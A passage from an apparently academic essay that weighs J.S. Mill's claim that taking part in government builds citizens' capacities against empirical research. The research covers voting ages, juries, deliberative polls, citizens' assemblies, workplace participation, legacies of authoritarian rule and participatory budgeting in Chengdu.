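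But the right to vote does seem to change what people do around an election. Leininger and colleagues surveyed over 10,000 young people after elections in three German states. They found no increase in political interest, sense of a duty to vote or either kind of efficacy among those who could vote. But in the week before the election, those who could vote had talked about politics with their families on 0.7 more days and with friends on about 0.5 more. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to have used a voting advice application, which compares a person's views with the parties' positions. Bruce and Costa Lima found something similar in Brazil, where compulsory voting made people more likely to watch the main television news, though only if they had just turned eighteen.

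Mill would have expected this. In the eighth chapter of *Considerations*, he compared people without votes to the audience in a courtroom, who don't have to follow the arguments as the jury does. The German teenagers seem to have paid more attention once they could vote, even though no single vote was likely to decide anything. This supports his premise that people think about what they can affect, and suggests that a very small share of influence may be enough. But this is evidence only of a brief rise in attention, and studies that looked for lasting changes in knowledge or interest mostly found none.

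### Chile's plebiscite

The best evidence that voting once can have a lasting effect on the voter comes from Chile. In October 1988, Augusto Pinochet's military government held a plebiscite on whether he should rule for another eight years, and he lost. Only people who had turned eighteen by 30 August, when registration closed, could vote. Kaplan, Saltiel and Urzúa (2022), in *Voting for Democracy*, compared people on either side of this cutoff. Those who had been old enough were 5.2 percentage points more likely to vote in the 2013 presidential election and 2.9 points more likely in 2017. These differences are large after a quarter of a century, given that only about half of adults voted in each election.

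Ordinary elections had much weaker effects. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison for Chile's next five presidential elections, and only three of their fifteen estimates were statistically significant. None was more than about a quarter as large as the plebiscite's effect on the same later election.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the plebiscite raised later turnout by getting far more people to register. It didn't make each new voter more likely to keep voting than an ordinary election did. Registration in Chile was permanent, and until 2009 registered people had to vote. Over 60% of those who were just old enough registered for the plebiscite, and in 2009 they were still 17 points more likely to be on the rolls than people born a week too late. Many of them had therefore spent two decades voting because the law required it, and what lasted until 2013 may have been that habit rather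 than the memory of voting out a dictator. Kaplan and colleagues measured only turnout and registration, so their results don't show whether these voters were any better at judging governments.

### Do the nulls refute Mill?

Long before anyone ran these tests, Mill gave a reason to expect elections to do little to build citizens' capacities. His 1840 review of Tocqueville (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII*) discusses France after the Revolution. Some of the French could elect the national legislature, but the central government did almost everything else for them. Mill argued that a political act that a citizen does only once in a few years, with nothing in his daily habits to prepare him for it, "leaves his intellect and moral dispositions very much as it found them". Holbein and colleagues found something very close to this.

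But the null results should not count as a success for Mill. In the same review he lists being an elector alongside sitting on a jury or a vestry, which ran a parish, as something that takes a man's ideas and feelings out of the narrow circle of making money. In *Considerations* he defended giving the vote to almost everyone partly because it would educate them. Mill can reconcile these remarks by saying that voting teaches people who also have public business to do between elections. Tocqueville's Americans ran nearly all their local affairs themselves, so an election gave them a use for what they already knew. But on that reading people learn mostly from the local business, and citizens who only vote learn about as much from voting as the French did.

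The studies' null results are strong evidence that voting itself doesn't make people better citizens, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether permanent exclusion under a despot makes people worse citizens. A German who is one day too young to vote in an election knows that there will be another in a few years, lives with people who vote, and learns about politics at school. Mill was worried about people who are certain that they will never have any influence.

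### Juries

Mill and Tocqueville both put more trust in juries, which are also easier to study because people don't volunteer for them. John Gastil and his colleagues compared American jurors' voting records before and after their service. They reported in 2002 that people who had served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict voted more often afterwards than alternates and people whose jury deadlocked or whose trial ended early. Their later research, published in 2010, linked jury service to following public affairs and to efficacy. They also found that the benefit was mainly for people who had seldom voted before.

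Chance plays a large part in which group a juror ends up in, since a juror can't control whether the defendant pleads guilty on the second morning. But a jury that can't agree may contain different sorts of people from one that can. A deadlock might also put jurors off politics, in which case the gap would partly reflect harm to one group and not only a benefit to the other. Still, jurors who considered more charges tended to vote more later, as one would expect if the deliberation itself had an effect.

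The result is a little hard to use in Mill's defence because the main outcome is turnout. If voting itself teaches people very little, a former juror who votes more has gained a capacity only if the extra voting is a sign of some other change.

### A weekend in Dallas

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, looked for that other change directly. In September 2019 they brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend. They had the voters discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about thirteen, and question experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questionnaires at about the same times. The researchers surveyed both groups again ten months later, and then just before and just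 after the 2020 presidential election.

By the end of the weekend, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Ten months later they had moved most of the way back, and their opinions had changed hardly more than the control group's. But the participants were now more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to follow the election campaign closely.

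They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This gain hadn't appeared at the end of the weekend but did appear during the next ten months, so the participants had probably picked the information up for themselves. Fishkin and colleagues call the whole pattern a "civic awakening". If it is real, it is roughly what Mill would have wanted, since he cared more about people's powers of judgement than about their particular opinions.

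The effects on voting were modest. Just before the election, 91% of the participants said they intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues estimated that participants' closer attention to the campaign raised their chance of intending to vote by about 2.5 percentage points, and that their greater confidence in their own opinions raised it by about one point. When the researchers asked people after the election whether they had voted, they no longer found an effect from confidence. The lasting gains were largest among the people who knew the least at the start.

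These results call for caution because the two groups differed before the weekend. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher in the control group, and the participants were somewhat more liberal. A year later, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group preferred him by only 4. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for education, party and earlier opinions, and found no sign that the gap came from people dropping out of the surveys. But those adjustments may miss other differences between people willing to spend a weekend discussing health policy with strangers and people who only fill in a form. Some participants might have become more engaged during an election year even without the weekend.

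### Citizens' assemblies in Lisbon and Austria

Lisbon's city government picks the members of its citizens' assembly at random, which makes selection effects less of a problem. Duarte and colleagues (2026) studied two editions of the assembly in *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*. After two full days of structured discussion, participants knew more about the issues and thought them more important. They were more confident that the authorities would listen (external efficacy), but no more confident in their own grasp of politics (internal efficacy). They also didn't get better at recognising how hard it is for a group to reach a decision, which is one of the first things one would expect an assembly to teach.

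Lisbon's gain in external efficacy gives Mill little support. The belief that the council listens is a view of the council, not a capacity, and a despot who occasionally consulted people politely could produce it too. The finding on trust is even less secure. An earlier version of the research, *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, reported no effect on trust in institutions, while the later version reports a rise and describes that part of the work as exploratory.

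Austria's assembly had even narrower effects. Disslbacher and colleagues found that participants learned a good deal about how wealth is distributed, and that their views moved closer on specific proposals, such as exempting the first million euros from a wealth tax. They found no measurable effect on participants' efficacy or wider civic engagement. They suggest this may be partly because the assembly had no formal connection to political institutions. That explanation would fit Mill's view that people need their thinking to have some practical effect, but it is a guess about one case.

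Some summaries of this research are more positive. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies* draws on nearly 70 studies and concludes that assemblies "reliably" increase participants' knowledge, skills and political efficacy. People Powered wants people to advocate for assemblies, so it isn't neutral. The Lisbon and Austrian results support its conclusion about knowledge but not about efficacy, and those studies deal with self-selection better than a simple before-and-after survey of volunteers can.

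People at an assembly seem to gain something from each other, beyond what they could learn by reading the briefing papers at home. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared public with individual deliberation and found public deliberation significantly more effective on many of their measures. This fits Mill's view that jurors learn from having to listen to the reasons of people with more practice.

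### Twenty minutes a week at work

Pateman thought the workplace was the most important place to train citizens, but she had no experiments to support this. Wu and Paluck (2020) ran two, which they report in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice*.

The larger experiment took place in a textile factory in China, with 1,752 sewing workers, nearly all women, in 65 groups. Every morning the supervisor of each group gave a twenty-minute talk about performance and wrote a production target for each worker on a whiteboard. Wu and Paluck picked some of the groups at random and changed one of these meetings each week for six weeks. A research assistant asked the workers to talk about problems and ideas while the supervisor kept quiet, and then each worker announced her own target. In the other groups, an assistant took notes while the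 supervisor talked as usual.

Wu and Paluck surveyed the workers four weeks after the last meeting. Some questions measured deference to authority, for example by asking whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children. The workers who had talked were less deferential, averaging 3.87 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.23 for the others. They were also less inclined to believe that people generally get what they deserve, and they reported more interest in politics and more say in family decisions. They thought better of their factory's management too, so they hadn't simply become more disgruntled.

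The other experiment involved 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. The supervisors ran the meetings themselves after some training in how to listen. Two weeks after the meetings ended, the staff who had taken part were again less deferential than the rest, scoring 2.70 against 2.90 on a seven-point scale. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Wu and Paluck didn't have time to ask this group about participation outside work.

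Wu and Paluck describe the changes as roughly one standard deviation, which is a lot for two hours of talking spread over six weeks, especially since psychologists usually treat deference to authority as a lasting part of a person's character. One reason for doubt is that the assistants who ran the meetings in the factory also came back with the questionnaires. They didn't know what Wu and Paluck hoped to find, but the workers knew that these visitors liked people to speak up, and some may have answered accordingly. All the reports of taking part outside work also came from the workers themselves, and Wu and Paluck say future research should check such reports against what people actually do.

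Even if the effect is real, it isn't obvious which capacity grew. A worker who no longer thinks that children should above all obey has moved away from the passive character Mill disliked. But she may be no better at judging whether a pension reform is sensible, and the researchers noted that the discussions gave workers no new information even about their own jobs. The experiment is better evidence for another of Mill's premises, that people stop trying when they are certain that trying is useless. Someone whose boss listens to her for twenty minutes a week may become a little less certain of that. She would then be more willing to act, though she might not yet be any more able.

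The meetings also gave the workers very little power. They could speak freely about the work, but they decided only their own targets, whereas Pateman wanted workers to share control of the whole factory. Sharing that control might have a much larger effect. The surveys may also have picked up a passing mood that would have faded in a few months however much control the workers had.

Before these experiments, most of the evidence on spillover, in which habits carry over from work into politics, came from surveys. Researchers asked employees how much say they had at work and compared the answers with their political attitudes. Wu and Paluck describe the support from these studies as mixed. This is more discouraging for Pateman than it sounds, because selection alone should produce a correlation. Confident people are more likely to get jobs in which they have a say, and more likely to think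 they have a say in the job they've got. If some surveys still showed no correlation, the participation they measured probably had little effect. This may be because much of what companies call participation only lets employees make suggestions.

### Which kinds of participation help, and for how long

The activities with the clearest effects all had participants discuss a particular issue, and most ended with a decision or recommendation. The most reliable gain was knowledge of that issue. Efficacy rose in Dallas, but only external efficacy rose in Lisbon, and there was no measurable change in Austria. Where researchers looked at turnout, it usually differed by a few percentage points.

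Nobody knows how long most of these gains last. Wu and Paluck stopped measuring after a month, and Fishkin and colleagues after a little more than a year. Only the Chilean study covers decades, and it measures only turnout and registration. A weekend or six short meetings also differ greatly from the life Mill had in mind, in which a person serves on a jury one year and a parish board the next. The gains from each activity might add up over a lifetime, or they might fade before the next activity starts. An experiment to find out which happens would need to assign people at random to years of public service, which no government is likely to allow.

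The moral part of Mill's claim is nearly untested. None of these studies measured whether former jurors or assembly members treat strangers more fairly, and participants could become better informed and more confident without caring more about others. The closest evidence is that party differences narrowed in Dallas, but that effect had mostly disappeared within ten months.

The demanding kinds of participation seem to build some capacities a little, mostly intellectual ones and the confidence to use them. This is less than Mill claimed for Athens, but his argument can still hold, because it requires only that people lose something by being excluded.

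The people who gain the most are often the least likely to volunteer. The jury effect was mainly in people who rarely voted, and the lasting gains in Dallas were largest among those who knew least, while the volunteers in Austria were already more engaged than everyone else. A scheme that relies on volunteers will therefore tend to educate people who need it less. Mill wanted every citizen to take a turn at some public function, and a government can get reluctant people to do this, as it does for juries, by drawing their names and making them turn up.

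## What authoritarian rule leaves behind in its citizens

Mill's argument is mainly about what people lose when a ruler shuts them out of government, which experiments on juries and weekend assemblies can't measure. Researchers can't take away people's say in government for decades, but wars and conquests have sometimes created natural experiments by drawing a border through a fairly uniform population and leaving one side under rulers who answered to nobody.

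If Mill is right, people who lived under a despot should still differ from those who did not after the regime has gone. They should be more likely to expect the authorities to deal with problems they could handle themselves, slower to join others in a shared task, more doubtful that their own efforts matter, and less concerned about strangers. These effects should be stronger in people who lived under the regime for longer, because the damage comes from lack of practice.

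Real despots exclude people from politics, but they also frighten them and often keep them poor. A natural experiment that finds these differences therefore supports Mill only if researchers can separate the effects of exclusion from those of fear and poverty.

### East Germans and the state

The Allies divided Germany in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans in either half wanted. Communists ruled the eastern half until 1990, when it very quickly adopted West Germany's institutions. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 to study the lasting effects of communist rule. The survey asked whether the state, private providers or a mixture of the two should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care.

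Asked who should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old, East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state". In 1997 the gap was about 15 to 18 percentage points, even between people with similar incomes, jobs and education. It was larger among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found evidence for two explanations. East Germans were used to the state providing this security, and they were more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. That belief sounds like the certainty of being powerless that Mill described, but it was also official doctrine, so East Germans may have learned it at school rather than from having no say in government.

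Wanting the state to pay for pensions doesn't obviously show a loss of capacity. Many Swedes want the same thing and have voted for it. The survey measured views on who should pay, not respondents' ability to organise. In the autumn of 1989 East Germans showed that they could organise a great deal. On 9 October about 70,000 people, most of whom had never voted in a free election, marched through Leipzig without knowing whether the police would shoot.

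If Mill is right, people should also recover once they have a share in government, and at first East Germans' views did move towards those of West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would close in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the change to younger people replacing older ones and the rest to individuals changing their minds. Their estimate was too optimistic, because between 2002 and 2017 individual East Germans on the whole stopped moving towards Western views, and the gap narrowed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. At that speed, East and West Germans would take almost another century to agree on who should support the sick. Even among young people born after reunification, those whose parents came from the East were more in favour of the state, wherever they lived themselves, which suggests that parents pass on some of their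 attitudes.

Migration may explain part of the gap. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the most self-reliant people left, those who stayed would favour the state even if communism had changed nobody. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln replied that individuals' views would never converge if migration had caused the gap, whereas the views they measured were converging. Their reply explains the years up to 2002 well, but it is less convincing for the part of the gap that remained. Migration could also help explain why the gap was larger among older people, who were adults when it was still possible to leave.

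### What the secret police add

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a huge network of informers. Because it organised its work by district, neighbouring counties on either side of a district boundary could have quite different numbers of informers although they were otherwise similar. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used these boundaries to estimate the effects of the spying. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to run their own businesses. The 2016 version also reports less social activity and more people moving away.

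The natural explanation for why East Germany's heavily watched counties did worse is that people who suspect a colleague of reporting on them learn to keep quiet, and go on doing so after the Stasi has gone. Residents of these counties may look like Mill's passive subjects, who keep to themselves and start nothing, but exclusion from government can't explain the difference, because people in the less watched counties had no say either.

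The comparison between counties shows that spying alone can produce much of what Mill predicted, so we can't tell from a difference between East and West Germans how much exclusion from government contributed. Exclusion may still be harmful, but the comparison can't test this because none of the counties had a share in government. A good despot would presumably not set neighbours to spy on each other, so his subjects could be spared the damage that spying does.

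### Fewer joiners after communism

Comparing many countries helps a little, because communist regimes differed in how harsh they were and how long they lasted. Pop-Eleches and Tucker, in *Associated with the Past?*, combined 157 surveys from 1990 to 2009, covering 24 formerly communist countries and 42 others. People in the formerly communist countries were less likely to take part in civic organisations, and the gap grew with the number of years a person had spent under communism, as Mill would expect if lack of practice is the cause.

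The effect of years spent under communism is hard to separate from the effect of age. In 1995 a sixty-year-old Pole had lived under communism for much longer than a twenty-five-year-old, but people of those ages differ everywhere. The surveys from other countries help because they show how participation normally changes with age.

*Associated with the Past?* found the strongest effects among people who had lived under communism as children, from about the age of six, and among those who grew up in the "post-totalitarian" years, when the regimes had mostly given up mass terror and settled for outward obedience. If fear were the main cause, people who grew up under Stalin should be the most withdrawn. The pattern is therefore some evidence for Mill, and for Tocqueville's view that a power can weaken people without tormenting them.

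Later communism was milder, but governments still expected people to belong to official unions and youth leagues and to attend parades that few people believed in. Someone who spent twenty years in organisations they couldn't easily refuse to join might avoid clubs afterwards because they were tired of meetings, not because they had lost the ability to run a club. A good despot who didn't pressure people to take part in such organisations would not have this effect.

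Other features of these countries also explain part of the deficit. Fewer people are religious, and churches are a common way into voluntary work. Communist governments discouraged religion, so they may be responsible for this, but through repression rather than by denying people a vote. Poverty may matter even more. In *Communist Legacies and post-communist political participation* (2013), a conference paper that used 218 surveys, Pop-Eleches and Tucker reported as a preliminary finding that economic factors explained most of the deficit in political activity. If so, Mill's explanation accounts for fairly little of it, at least for political activity.

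Their later book, *Communism's Shadow* (2017), applies the same approach to opinions, examining how years of exposure to communism affected people's views of democracy, markets, welfare and the equality of women and men. People with more exposure tended to be less favourable to democracy and to markets. ZOiS's *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview with both researchers, describes these legacies as surprisingly consistent. The findings bear on one of Mill's conditions for representative government, that the people should be willing to have it. They are weak evidence about people's capacities, since a person can reason well and still distrust elections, particularly if her country's first free ones coincided with mass unemployment.

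### Italian towns that governed themselves

The evidence closest to Mill's explanation of how the damage happens comes from medieval Italy. In the eleventh century the Holy Roman Empire was losing its hold on the north, and people in some towns swore to help each other and deal with common problems together. These towns, called communes, chose their own officials, ran their own courts and made laws in the name of the people. Far more people took part in public business than under a duke or a bishop, though the communes weren't democracies in the modern sense. Other northern towns never became independent.

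*Long-Term Persistence* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2016) compares over 5,000 Italian towns. Those that governed themselves as communes in the Middle Ages have about two more nonprofit organisations per thousand inhabitants than similar towns, which average about six. They are also more likely to have an organ donors' association, and their pupils cheat less in a national mathematics test. Among the former communes, those that fought the emperor for independence have the most organisations, followed by those that stayed neutral and then those that sided with him, though even these have more than towns that were never communes. The effect on organisations is about half as large among the 400 biggest towns, which suggests that town size explains some of it.

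Some towns may have become communes because their people were already good at cooperating. Guiso and colleagues test this by looking at bishops, who could help to enforce the townspeople's sworn pact by threatening to exclude anyone who broke it from communion. Northern towns that had a bishop before the year 1000 were therefore more likely to become communes, and they have more organisations today. In the south, where Norman kings prevented communes from forming, towns with early bishops have no more organisations than others. Neither do northern towns that got a bishop only after 1400, too late to help form a commune. So early bishops seem to have made a lasting difference only where they could help a town to govern itself. However, southern towns with early bishops are also more likely to have an organ donors' association, which doesn't fit this explanation, though the effect is smaller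 than in the north.

No commune has existed for centuries, so something must have carried the effect from one generation to the next. Guiso and colleagues think it was self-efficacy, the belief that your own efforts can change things, in school and work as well as politics. People who lack it don't try, so they fail, and they take their failure as proof that they were right. They then pass this attitude on to their children. Mill's premise was much the same, that people stop trying when they are certain it is useless, but he was thinking of one person's lifetime rather than five hundred years.

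Researchers tested the idea with a questionnaire that about 275,000 Italian pupils filled in at the end of middle school. It asked, for example, why a Christmas project had gone so badly that the teacher wanted it done again. Pupils scored higher if they put their successes down to effort and their failures down to bad luck, a difficult task or lack of help. Pupils in former communes scored slightly higher, by 13% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary, in this case between towns.

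The scoring is also odd. A pupil who admits that her project failed because she made no effort scores lower than one who blames bad luck, although she seems to believe more firmly that effort matters. The questionnaire may partly measure how ready children are to excuse themselves. Mill wanted people to find out which of their ideas were wrong, and blaming failure on luck makes that harder.

The Norman kingdom in the south is perhaps the closest example in this research of a well-run despotism. It kept order, and when it began the south was richer than the north. Today the south has about half as many nonprofit organisations per person as the north. In the 2008 version of their research, Guiso and colleagues attributed at least half of the difference in social capital, meaning the trust and habits of cooperation that help people act together, to the fact that southern towns were never free.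 But many other rulers have governed the south in the eight hundred years since the Normans, some of them badly, so Norman rule may not be solely responsible.

One finding favours a kind of despotism. Many communes eventually gave one lord power for life, and these former communes have about 1.2 more organisations per thousand inhabitants than the ones that didn't. Guiso and colleagues explain that these lords often kept the town's institutions, while other communes tended to fall under a neighbouring city that abolished theirs. If that is right, townspeople lost less under a lord who let them go on running the town than townspeople whose institutions were abolished.

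### Strong rulers and cooperative villages

Vietnam is harder to explain with Mill's argument. Dai Viet, the old kingdom in the north, had a strong central government. The south lay at the edge of the Khmer (Cambodian) empire, where power depended on personal ties between patrons and their followers. Both were monarchies whose subjects had no share in governing the country. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) compares places just on either side of the old boundary. Villages on the Dai Viet side have been better at organising public goods and helping poorer members, through both local government and associations, and they have been more prosperous for the past 150 years.

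A powerful state under an absolute monarch left people better able to act together than a looser state did. The explanation Dell and colleagues give fits Mill's argument better than the result does. The village was the basic unit of government in Dai Viet, and they argue that running its affairs made cooperation a habit that outlasted the kingdom, a process Tocqueville would have recognised. But Mill's claim has to be narrower, because the villagers evidently developed these abilities without any say in who ruled them or what laws he made.

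In Sierra Leone the main problem is how to measure capacities. Each chiefdom's paramount chief must come from one of the families that the British recognised as ruling families. Some chiefdoms have many such families, while others have only one or two, so the chief has few rivals. In *Chiefs* (2013), Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson found that places with fewer ruling families do worse on schooling, child health, jobs outside farming and household possessions. Rulers with little competition govern worse, as James Mill would have expected.

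But villagers in those places respect the chief's authority more and take part more in local organisations and meetings. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what John Stuart Mill predicted. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the chiefs have captured the organisations that should hold them to account, and use them to control people. If they are right, high attendance at meetings may show only that the chief expects people to come.

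Counting organisations or members can overstate civic engagement. The problem is smaller in Italy, where no one in power has a reason to fill an organ donors' association, than in countries where people joined organisations to please the authorities. A researcher counting memberships in East Germany in 1985, for example, would have found very high numbers, partly for this reason.

### Honesty under a well-run state

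Most of these regimes governed badly, but the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, governed well by the standards of its region. An outsider named Shyaam founded it in the early seventeenth century. It had a professional bureaucracy, police, courts of appeal and extensive public works. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river and traced their descent to the same ancestor, had no state at all. An anthropologist who studied them wrote that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey, and they had much more violence than the Kuba. Whether people ended up inside the kingdom depended largely on the rivers.

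Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, tested 499 people living in the city of Kananga who had roots in or near the old Kuba kingdom. Each participant went alone into a tent with a die, two envelopes and thirty banknotes, worth two or three days' wages in all. Before every roll they decided in their heads which colour would let them keep the next note and which would give it to somebody else. Nobody could tell whether an individual had cheated, but a group of honest people would give away about half the notes. On average people gave away only a third, and Kuba descendants gave away about one note fewer than everyone else. The gap was somewhat larger between the central Kuba groups and the Lele, who are the fairest comparison.

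In a second game, people could pocket some of the money. One in ten Kuba participants did so, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five of the others. Kuba participants were about as generous as the rest when they could choose how much to give away, so the difference seems to be in how they treat rules, not in how much they care about other people. Only 80 of the participants were Kuba, and the comparisons with the Lele rest on about a hundred people or fewer, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

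The researchers think the kingdom's success caused the difference. When police and courts make people behave, parents have less reason to teach their children to behave for its own sake. Kuba parents were less likely to think it important to teach obedience, responsibility, respect and unselfishness. They didn't differ significantly from other parents on imagination or independence.

The evidence from the Kuba kingdom is some of the best that being well governed can weaken a moral capacity, and it contradicts Mill's claim that good police and fair taxes improve people. But it doesn't show that having no say in government causes this, because the Kuba king had to work with councils, one of which could veto his orders, and juries heard cases. If an effective state makes people less scrupulous when nobody is watching, an elected government with good police might do so too. The result is closer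 to Humboldt's view that people stop doing for themselves what the state does for them than to Mill's view that they need a share in the state.

### What a fair test would need

An adequate test of Mill's argument would compare two groups of people who started out alike and have lived for decades under honest courts, with enough money, a free press and no reason to fear the police. Only one group, chosen by something close to chance, would have had a say in government. Researchers would then measure what people can do as well as what they think, perhaps by asking them to compare two budgets, organise neighbours to solve a problem, or divide money fairly between strangers. The evidence from Sierra Leone shows why counting clubs wouldn't be enough.

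Singapore is rich and orderly, but it holds elections and there is no closely matched country to compare it with. Bhutan's kings came fairly close to being good despots, but nobody measured their subjects' capacities before the kings handed over power. The Jesuit missions provide evidence about schooling but not about self-government.

Washington, D.C., is a more promising case than East Germany. In 1874 Congress abolished the city's elected government, and commissioners appointed by the president ran it for most of the next century. Residents could not vote for president until 1964 or elect a mayor and council until 1974, and they have never had a voting member of Congress. Their neighbours in Maryland could vote in all these kinds of elections, and both groups had the same national newspapers, federal courts and constitutional rights. Because Washington's residents were excluded without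 a Stasi, they were more like the good despot's subjects than East Germans were, though the commissioners were not wise rulers.

The comparison would be imperfect because people could choose which side of the line to live on, and many Washingtonians were civil servants from elsewhere or Black families from southern states where officials had kept them from voting. Residents also knew that the rest of the country voted, and some campaigned for years to get their own elections back, so they weren't certain that nothing they did would matter. A small difference between the two sides therefore would not refute Mill, but a large one, after allowing for race, income and schooling, would be better evidence for him than anything from East Germany. The people who came of age under the commissioners are now about seventy or older.

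## Can small or supervised forms of self-government do the same work?

A good despot could keep war, taxation and the law for himself and let people practise on decisions that are local, limited or easy to reverse. That would give them more say than residents of Washington, D.C., had under the commissioners who ran the city for most of a century and controlled even the paving of streets. If this worked, his subjects would develop their capacities and still benefit from his judgement where mistakes would do serious harm. Daniel Bell proposes a version of this for China, with village elections at the bottom and selected officials at the top.

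Mill predicted that such a despot would sooner or later clash with the people he had allowed to develop. His prediction leaves open whether the arrangement would teach them anything while it lasted.

### Mill on local government as a school

In chapter 15 of *Considerations*, Mill calls local institutions the "chief instrument" of the public education of citizens. Between elections, he says, most people can take part in national politics only by reading newspapers, going to meetings and writing to the authorities. They practice thinking but have no responsibility for acting, and most people in that position just take in somebody else's opinions. Local bodies give many people a turn in office, where they can't leave all the thinking to others because they have to make decisions, such as which poor families get relief this winter. Local posts also educate people further down the social scale,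 because the upper classes mostly don't want these jobs.

Mill was willing to accept somewhat worse administration for the sake of this education. He thought education could count for more in town government than in Parliament, because less depends on how well a town is run. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, because it gives a rule for sorting decisions: the case for letting learners decide is stronger when a mistake would do less harm.

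But Mill thought a council would teach little unless some of its members already knew more than the rest. Without able members and outside scrutiny, he expected it to become "a school of evil instead of good", in which people learned to look after their own interests at public expense. He therefore wanted each town to have one council for all its business, because he thought able people would not join a Drainage Commission. He opposed separate councils for small villages, because he thought any talent in a village tended to belong to one man, who would end up dominating the place. He thought town meetings like the ones Tocqueville admired in New England could work tolerably only in very unusual circumstances.

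Mill would also have limited the local vote to people who paid local taxes and given extra votes to those with more money at stake. He saw local government as a school for citizens, but the tax requirement would have excluded some of the people who had the least practice in self-government elsewhere.

### Low stakes, token power and a ruler who can overrule

Small forms of self-government can have low stakes, no real power, or a ruler who can overrule them. These features often occur together, but they affect learning differently.

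A parish council that chooses where to put a bench has full power over a small matter. Its members have a reason to think about the choice because it will be carried out, but they won't learn much from making it.

A citizens' panel on nuclear weapons discusses a very important matter, but the minister can ignore its report. Its members may learn a lot about missiles, but if Mill is right about what makes people think, they will stop trying once they find out that ministers ignore such reports.

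A town council that runs a hospital under a minister's veto has real power as long as the minister seldom uses the veto. Mill had no objection to supervision. He wanted Parliament to set the rules for local taxes and poor relief, and central officials to advise councils and publicise their failures. He would let towns "mismanage their own interests" but not harm other people or oppress a minority. In extreme cases the central government could dissolve a council, but not appoint a new one. He borrowed the French politician Charles de Rémusat's comparison of a government that tries to do everything to a schoolmaster who does his pupils' work for them. Mill added that a government that shows nobody how to do anything is like a school with no trained teacher.

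A good despot could follow all these rules, but he would find it harder than a minister does, because he knows the better answer to every question. If the council is about to buy the wrong boiler, he has to let it. The members can still learn from everything else they decide if he steps in to prevent harm to a neighbouring town, but if he steps in because he knows more about boilers, they will soon learn to wait for him.

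### Residents' budgets in Chengdu

Chengdu, a city of over 20 million people in western China, is an unusually direct test because its residents have no say in who governs the country. In *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (2024), Wu, Mai and colleagues report on a scheme that let residents decide how to spend their community's budget. Any registered household could propose a project, and residents discussed the proposals and voted on them, online or in person. They could also ask a neighbour to act as a "local expert", so a construction worker might check a plan for a village road.

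The scheme covered 349 communities. The researchers paired similar communities and randomly chose which of each pair would begin about six months before the other. Interviewers then surveyed 7,851 residents in 19 communities that had started early and 20 that were still waiting to start. They chose residents to represent the whole community, whether or not they had taken part, so the results can't simply reflect the enthusiasm of volunteers.

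The survey asked about nine activities unrelated to the budget. The table shows how much more common each was in the communities that started early. A separate group of 200 people in mainland China had rated how risky each activity was.

| Activity, from least to most risky | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Doing volunteer work | +12.2 |
| Donating money or goods | +10.7 |
| Voting in neighbourhood committee elections | +7.0 |
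| Attending or following policy meetings | +4.7 |
| Donating blood | +2.7 (not quite significant) |
| Joining an authorised march | +1.9 |
| Expressing views to officials | +2.2 (not significant) |
| Expressing views through the media | +5.6 |
| Petitioning | −0.2 (not significant) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the scheme had larger effects on safer activities. Their figures support this less clearly than the table suggests, because few people did the riskier activities to begin with. Relative to the waiting communities, expressing views through the media rose by 86% and authorised marching by 74%, compared with 58% for volunteering and 14% for voting. Petitioning, the riskiest activity, didn't rise at all, probably because people were afraid. A good despot wouldn't punish petitioners, so his subjects might petition more.

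Residents of the early communities also felt more strongly that they had a voice. They saw more need for improvement in the central government than other residents did, scoring 1.80 against 1.61 on a four-point scale, but they were slightly more satisfied with the country's policies. Mill would have expected people with some practice in governing to ask more of their rulers, but there is no sign here of the conflict with rulers that he also expected. Wu and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments may adopt such schemes because they improve public services and people's opinion of official policy more than they increase demands on the government.

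The effects may be smaller than reported. Residents described their own behaviour, and the authorities like to hear about volunteering and donating. The organisers estimated that at least a fifth of eligible residents used the scheme's app. If only that fifth had changed, about three in five of them would have had to take up volunteering to produce a 12-point gap. Either the scheme also affected neighbours who never used the app, or some people exaggerated.

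Still, the experiment provides evidence about care for shared interests, which the studies of juries and assemblies lacked. It doesn't show whether residents became better at judging a budget, because nobody tested that.

### Village committees in Sierra Leone and Congo

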